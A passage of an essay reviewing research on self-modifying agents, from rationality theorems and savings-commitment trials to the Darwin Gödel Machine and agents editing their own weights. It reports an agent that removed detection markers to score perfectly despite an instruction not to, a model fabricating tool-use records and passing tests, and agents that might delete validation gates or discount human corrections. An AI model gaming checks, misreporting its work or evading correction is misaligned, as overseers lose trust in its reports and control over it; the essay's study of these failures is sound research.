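The result about beliefs offers limited reassurance, because it compares the agent with one that has the same false beliefs and can't modify itself. An agent that was going to correct its beliefs might do better by staying as it was. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often make a learning agent try things at random, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false world model. Suppose a program believes that one lever gives 0.5 units of reward and another gives 0.4, when the other really gives 0.8. Its designers made it pull a random lever one time in ten. By its own beliefs, this habit loses an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 units per pull. If the program can delete the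 habit, it will, and it will never learn that the other lever is better. Tětek and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this program, because an agent with such a habit chooses imperfectly even before it modifies itself.

### How bad is the worst case?

All these limits describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that their results don't mean every such agent will do this badly. The lever-pressing series goes so badly because its designer set it up that way. An ε-optimiser may choose a successor that is slightly worse than the best, but it need not use its whole tolerance at every handover or make every mistake in the same direction. A later version might also notice a fault and repair it.

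Tětek and colleagues also studied random errors in utilities and beliefs. In their example with random errors in utilities, the agent still lost a quarter of the worst-case amount on average. They have no such result for errors in choosing, even though those are the errors that grow. They suspect, but have not shown, that many realistic agents would follow a similar pattern over long periods. Their model leaves out people who might correct the agent, and it lets the agent make any modification at any time.

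So the theorem shows that an agent being nearly rational doesn't guarantee that its distant successors will be nearly rational too. It doesn't establish how often they become less rational.

### When a better score stops meaning anything

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that learn rules from examples and can change which rules they are able to represent. They measure the capacity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label "yes" or "no" in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes to every number above k" have a VC dimension of one, because they can label any single number either way, but none of them labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no". Rules that can switch between "yes" and "no" up to nine times along the number line have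 a VC dimension of ten.

More capacity lets an agent fit its examples better, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that it will do well on new cases. Suppose coin tosses decided the labels of its ten examples. With nine switches the agent can fit all ten, but it will still get half of all new cases wrong.

Learning theory guarantees that, for some sets of rules, a learner given enough examples will very probably get close to the best rule in the set, whatever process produces the examples. This guarantee exists only if the set's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is finite. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps the guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into. A later version of their paper makes clear that the limit has to apply to all the reachable rules taken together. For example, an agent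 might hold only one rule at a time, which has a VC dimension of zero, and rewrite that rule after every example to fit everything it had seen. Each version would pass a capacity check on its own, but the agent could reach any pattern of labels.

An agent can cross the boundary because, in the model, it accepts any edit that it can prove will raise its utility immediately. If its utility increases with its fit to the present data and includes a small bonus for capacity, and it can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit, it will keep accepting such edits forever.

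The bonus makes this proof less surprising, since an agent that values capacity for its own sake will add more of it. Without the bonus, an agent might stop growing once it fitted all its data, though its perfect score could already be meaningless by then. The model's agent also judges each edit by its immediate effect on utility, whereas a realistic agent that understood statistics would consider how well it was going to do on new cases and might refuse the edit. The result is therefore a warning about agents that use their present score as a stand-in for what they want.

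An agent that shrinks its memory to save resources could also lose the ability to learn something very simple. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that moves to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. It can no longer learn rules of the form "yes to every number from k upwards" when k could be any whole number, because a machine with, for example, eight possible memory states can't distinguish more than eight values of k.

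### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept an edit only if the new rule belongs to a family whose capacity is below a cap and makes clearly fewer errors on validation examples that the agent didn't learn from. The agent has to choose the family before it looks at those examples.

Suppose there are enough validation examples that, for every rule in the family, the measured error rate is very probably within three percentage points of the true one. If the agent wants each edit to reduce its true error rate by at least one point, it has to require a measured improvement of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points. For example, if the old rule's measured error rate is 30%, the new rule's must be 23% or less. The old rule's true error rate is then very probably at least 27% and the new rule's at most 26%, so the edit reduces the true error rate by at least one point.

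Under these conditions, something like the monotone claim is true, at least for error rates. With high probability, every accepted edit makes the agent more accurate. But the agent also has to reject many edits that would have helped, such as one that would cut its error rate from 30% to 25%. It will also eventually stop improving. If its true error rate starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has a rate of 20%, it can accept at most ten edits of this kind.

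In one experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 35% of the labels on 150 training examples to add noise, then let a program fit increasingly complicated curves to them. A program that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen its fit to the training data had an error rate of 40.9% on new examples. A program that used the two gates had an error rate of 35.0%. This fits the theory, but the test was small, with five runs. The cap was 31 and the most complicated curve available had degree 30, so the validation gate may account for most of the improvement.

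In another experiment, the set of rules stayed the same and the program changed only how long it trained. The program that stopped at a preset limit had a smaller gap between its performance on training examples and new ones than the program that kept training.

### What a careful agent would have to know

Perhaps a cautious agent would foresee this decline. It could allow for its own imperfection and test every successor before handing over control.

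Knowing that it is imperfect may not help an agent much. Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors. A chess program that misjudges one position in twenty can't correct for this unless it can identify which positions it is misjudging. It would learn more by playing games, because its opponents will exploit a bad move whether or not the program can identify what was wrong with it.

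The agent also has to know how long a test should last. The lever-pressing series would score perfectly on any trial of up to 44 steps. An agent could find the problem by reading the later versions' code, which is easy for a fixed list of versions but much harder for a successor that will keep learning and redesigning itself. If the agent requires a proof, it faces the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

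An agent can also mistake luck for improvement. Suppose it tests 1,000 useless successors on the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and each of them guesses at random. About six will get at least 16 right, and an agent that adopted the best one would think it had made great progress. The two gates prevent this because the margin allows for every rule in the family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation examples. This works only if the agent doesn't adjust the family, the cap or the margin after seeing the results, and if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The agent can't confirm that second condition from its past examples alone, because the world may change.

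A successor can also do well today and still be hard to correct later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that receives rewards for its task and corrections from people. If it gradually gives the corrections less weight, it may keep improving at its task, and an ordinary test won't reveal the change. They suggest giving the successor a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much it learns from them.

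Their own small experiment shows how hard this may be to measure. They trained one program up to a limit and another well past it. Both labelled about 92% of cases correctly. After the same corrective training, accuracy on new correction cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first program and 0.44 for the second. The reported spread in each gain was more than 0.3 points, so the difference is only weak evidence that the longer training did any harm.

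Even a good test can fail to protect an agent that is able to edit it. Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent can't edit the gates, or if every edit keeps the same cap. An ε-optimiser might well delete a gate if it expected to lose less than ε by doing so, and nothing would then stop its successors from growing past the cap.

An imperfect agent can use tests to improve steadily only if it already has a measure of success that it can't edit, that covers a long enough period, and that is more reliable than its own judgement. An agent with a narrow task, such as labelling examples, may be able to meet these conditions. They are much harder to meet for an agent that acts in the world over a long time and can't check most of its successors' choices against a right answer.

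Keeping a copy of the original agent is an easier precaution. Tětek and colleagues show that wherever the agent is an ε-optimiser, returning to its original policy loses at most ε, and elsewhere it may gain much more. At step 45, restoring the original lever-presser would recover almost all of the 10 units. But something has to trigger the switch, and the agent can't rely on its 45th version to do it.

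## What people and self-modifying programs have done

Omohundro cited people's wish to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reply in *AI prediction case study 5* that people with no such wish should then count as evidence against it. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Other people drink even though it damages their brains, or reject high-powered careers. Financial traders probably come closest to maximising expected utility, and they try to do so only at work.

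Some philosophers think an AI could have any motivation that a human could have. If so, Omohundro needs a reason to expect AIs to want rationality when so many people don't. Those people might want it too if they became superintelligent, but Armstrong and his colleagues point out that Omohundro offers no evidence that they would.

A commenter on their post thought that human limits explain most of it. Learning takes time that people could spend earning, their working lives are short, their minds slow down with age, and they often discount the future by 10% a year or more. Suppose some training takes 10 units of effort now and brings one unit of benefit a year afterwards. For a person with 40 working years left and a 10% discount rate, the benefits are worth about 9.8 units now, so the training isn't worthwhile. For a program with no expected end date and a 1% discount rate, they are worth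 100.

Another commenter added that an agent that values rationality only as a means should sometimes give some up for pleasure. Such an agent can still have a use for rationality, just as someone who spends money on a holiday can still have a use for money.

These replies are fair, but one could use them to excuse almost any failure to improve. A better test is what people do when they know they have a particular fault and somebody offers them an inexpensive remedy. Economists have run several such trials.

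### Locking money away

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), worked with a small rural bank in the Philippines to offer customers a savings account that they couldn't withdraw from, except in an emergency, until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so people who trusted their later selves had no obvious reason to want it.

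Of the 710 customers who received the offer, 202 accepted. Most of them also bought a locked cash box to which only the bank had a key, although it was easy to break open. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group chosen for the offer, including people who had turned it down, than in the control group. That difference was 81% of average savings before the trial.

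The economists had asked everyone beforehand to choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. About a quarter were impatient when the smaller sum was available immediately, but patient when both were some way off. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the locked account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was weak enough that it could have been chance.

Some people seem to recognise a fault in themselves and accept a restriction to deal with it, which supports the incentive claim. But the lock only took away the customers' opportunity to spend. Their taste for spending stayed the same, so they hadn't modified themselves in the way a program could.

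### A bet on giving up smoking

The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a test of it on a sample of 2,000 people. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. This is a cleaner test of self-control than a savings account, which people might also use to keep money away from their spouses or relatives.

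Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up, and they deposited 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income. After a year, when no deposits were at stake, the bank tested people again without warning. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the control group passed, depending on how the economists counted people who missed the test. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among those who had received the offer. Another group received cards with pictures of diseased lungs and bad teeth, which had little or no effect.

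This contract is closer to self-repair than a locked account is, because some people's new habits lasted after the contract ended. It isn't clear that the money was responsible, though. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that some clients also had frequent visits from deposit collectors, which may have helped.

Two thirds of the people who signed up failed the test. They may have overestimated their willpower, but signing could still have been a sensible gamble. Those who failed lost an average of 277 pesos (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*), so the expected loss from signing was about 0.66 × 277 = 183 pesos. If the offer affected only the 11% who accepted it, then even by the lower estimate of its effect, signing raised a smoker's chance of quitting by 3.4/11, or about 31 percentage points. The contract was then worthwhile for anyone who valued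 quitting at more than 183/0.31, or about 590 pesos, which is slightly more than these smokers spent on cigarettes in six months.

### Choosing a penalty that is too small

The clients' choices are harder to defend in another trial in the Philippines, run by the economist Anett John. John helped 913 people, mostly on low incomes, plan how to save for a coming expense such as school fees. She then offered a random half of them a contract to pay regular instalments, with a penalty for default that they chose themselves and that would go to charity. She offered a quarter a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest nothing further.

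Twenty-seven per cent of those offered the instalment contract accepted it. By the time people's goals fell due, about 130 days later on average, the group offered the contract had saved 429 pesos more per person than the control group, which had saved an average of 27 pesos. Offering a locked account raised savings by 148 pesos.

Yet 55% of the people who signed the instalment contract defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults happened immediately after the client opened the account, and most clients either stopped then or completed the whole plan. Defaults caused by bad luck should have been spread across every stage of the plan, so John suspects that many clients had chosen a penalty too small to keep them to it.

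Suppose a savings plan requires 300 units of sacrifice at the start and brings 400 units of benefit later. Well in advance, the saver values the plan at 400 − 300 = 100 units. But when it is time to start, she counts later benefits at only half their value, so the plan seems to be worth 200 − 300 = −100 units. She would then go through with it only if backing out brought an immediate penalty of more than 100 units.

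If she thinks she will count later benefits at 70%, she expects to value the plan at 280 − 300 = −20, so a penalty of 30 looks like enough. She doesn't want a bigger one in case an emergency stops her from saving. She signs, defaults and loses 30 units. If she had known nothing about her weakness, she would have seen no need for a contract and lost nothing. If she had understood it fully, she would have chosen a bigger penalty or not signed.

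John found a similar pattern among people with equally inconsistent preferences about time. Those who seemed more aware of this inconsistency were less likely to sign, but when they did, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. John considers other explanations, including household conflict and excessive optimism about income, and doesn't claim that everyone who defaulted was worse off for having tried.

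Other contracts have had mixed results. John's review of earlier studies includes one in which people won only 20% of their bets on their own weight loss, and another in which 63% kept a pledge never to go two weeks without visiting the gym. The weak contracts show how the monotone claim can fail. Someone can correctly identify a fault, choose the right kind of remedy, and still end up worse off because she misjudged how bad the fault is.

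### A program that rewrites its own code

A program that can edit itself doesn't need a bank to hold it to its plans. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built and tested, is a family of coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The language model never changes, but the agents can rewrite the rest. One round usually goes like this:

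1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's record of a task it failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests this new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

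After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at each problem and choosing the best. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved code scored 59.5%.

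The archive is there because a search that relies on test scores can get stuck. At two points in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, and this run would not have produced that agent. The agents didn't choose to risk keeping lower-scoring versions, because the archive and the method of choosing parents are outside the code they can edit.

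### Do the individual edits help?

A rising best score doesn't show that a typical edit is an improvement. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, examined the Darwin Gödel Machine's public records. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Edits raised the score by 1.1 percentage points on average, but their individual effects varied widely.

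The edits also did not seem to fix the particular failures that had prompted them. Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 produced an agent that solved the task that had prompted the edit. About 16 would be expected to do so if that task were no more likely to be fixed than the parent agent's other failures.

Selection can produce a rising score even when the edits don't help on average. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score by six points. A system that makes two edited copies and continues from the better one will gain an average of

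¾ × 6 − ¼ × 6 = 3 points per round.

Rong He simulated the SWE-bench run using edits with an average effect of zero. The median best score across the simulated runs was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. This suggests that the improvement may have come mainly from competition, one of Grace's three routes to coherence, rather than from the agents' skill at improving themselves. But the simulation took some of its settings from the real run, and the result doesn't rule out other explanations.

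Self-editing clearly produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the original agent made all the edits. The original agent's success rate fell as the agents it was editing became less like itself.

He also asked a small language model to revise its own written instructions after it saw a question it had got wrong. With the original instructions, which were sound, the model answered 143 of 180 questions correctly. On average, a revision fixed about ten of the 37 wrong answers but made about 44 of the correct ones wrong. Many of the new errors occurred because the model had rewritten a line about the length and format of its answers and then ran out of space or answered in the wrong form, not because of its reasoning.

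When He planted mistaken rules in the instructions, 21 of 28 revisions raised the score, and the average gain across all 28 was 5.4 percentage points. So an edit is more likely to help an agent with an obvious fault than one that already works well, because the second has fewer faults to fix and more working parts that an edit could break. In a later experiment, He kept the line about format outside the text that the model could edit, and most of the damage disappeared. Other details had changed too, but this is some evidence for protecting parts of an agent from its own edits.

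One of the planted rules was to write numbers as words. When the model answered "five", the marking scheme rejected it because the expected answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions made after such a failure fixed the problem. In six cases, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, when following it had caused the failure. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The model was using the mistaken rule to judge its own mistakes, much like the agent that is certain that 51 is prime.

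### Gaming the measure

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on a fault in the language model itself. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a record of using a tool that it hadn't used, including successful test results. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, so the researchers' scoring program detected made-up records by looking for those markers in the model's own text.

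One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the log markers that the scoring program used to detect imaginary tool use, despite an instruction not to change them. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting imaginary tool use from its output, so selecting agents by score alone would have favored the one that cheated.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it. Hiding the code evidently wasn't enough, because the agents could still edit something that the score depended on. Krueger's picture-labelling program could have raised its score in the same way, by tampering with the test.

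### Stronger successors

A high score may also be a poor guide to an agent's ability to improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers found that the agents with the best scores didn't always have the best descendants, so their system chooses which agent to modify based on the results of each agent's whole line of descent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites their theorem that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of agents' ability to improve would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine.

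In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the edits themselves by giving the agent more evidence. Their agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. On a 60-task subset of Polyglot, its score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same starting score, with the same number of edits and tests. On SWE-bench, both systems started at 68.3%; the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3%.

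Improvement on one test didn't always carry over to others. Liu and colleagues took agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on part of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Their own agent scored 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the original. The Huxley-Gödel agent, which had gained 27 points on Polyglot, scored only 13.3%, though the drop may be noise because the set of tasks was small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better evidence doesn't guarantee a correct edit.

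Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers have since let the agents change the way they make changes. In the original system, people had written the procedure for proposing edits, and the agents couldn't alter it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made it part of the code that each agent can rewrite. They tested the new system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing the reward functions used to train a simulated robot. The table sets their results beside the original system's on SWE-bench:

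| Version of the system | SWE-bench (original system) | Paper review (hyperagents) | Robot training (hyperagents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Each SWE-bench figure is the best score from a single run, and the other figures are medians over five runs. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't answer in the required format, so learning the format accounts for part of the gain. Even so, the systems without an archive did badly in all three cases. These systems always build on their latest version, so they can't return to an earlier one after a bad edit.

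The hyperagents also got better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents from the earlier paper and robot tasks and had them produce new agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents produced much better graders within 50 rounds, helped by changes such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. Agents from the original system achieved almost nothing, even though the researchers had adapted that system to the earlier tasks. *Hyperagents* doesn't claim that this improvement speeds up over time or continues without limit.

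An agent that edits its own language model may be the closest thing yet to Omohundro's self-inspecting agent. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave household tasks in a text-based simulation to a model with 27 billion parameters, and let it edit its own weights between work sessions. The agent read its records and found that about a third of its steps had produced no action because it kept reasoning until it hit the length limit. It traced this habit to a pattern in its internal activity and changed one block of its weights to weaken that pattern.

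The agent then compared its edited and unedited versions 13 times and ran a final check on 256 tasks that it hadn't been able to use earlier, which the edit passed. On new tasks, the share of steps without an action fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

The model kept only this one edit in four sessions and withdrew the rest. In one session, its own small tests showed an improvement that the final check didn't confirm. Smaller models from the same family did worse under the same procedure. A 4-billion-parameter model found no edit that helped, and a 9-billion-parameter model edited itself without running any comparisons and failed the final check.

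This agent found and removed a habit that used up its resources for no benefit, as Omohundro predicted. It also didn't get worse, but that was largely because the procedure resembled the validation gate that Wang, Dorchen and Jin proposed. Without the final check, the 9-billion-parameter model would have kept a bad edit.

### Coherence in language models

None of these scores measures rationality. An agent can write better programs and still have circular preferences. The household agent's wasted steps are closer to irrationality, but the researchers measured completed tasks, not whether its preferences were consistent.

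*Utility Engineering* (2025) measures consistency more directly. It reports experiments in which language models chose between outcomes in many situations, and checks whether a single utility function could account for their answers. A model whose preferences form a loop, like the fruit trader's, would fail this check. More capable models gave more coherent answers. But these are stated preferences, and a model might not act on them when it has a task to do.

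In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task repeatedly and separated their error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They measured incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance, so its incoherence is 1.

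Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks and leading models they tested, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so the researchers doubt that size alone will solve the problem.

This is consistent with *Utility Engineering*, because the two papers measure different things. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still fail unpredictably on a long task. Incoherence in Hägele and colleagues' sense, the share of error that comes from variance, can also rise while a model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 3, its total error drops from 20 to 4, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 75%.

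Both studies compare models that developers trained, and neither let a model change itself. If larger models have more coherent preferences, that is evidence about what training produces, not about what an agent would do with access to its own code. A direct test would give an agent the same choices before and after it modified itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be a poor subject because its first and best agents use the same language model and would probably state much the same preferences. An agent that edits its own weights, like the one in the household simulation, would be better.
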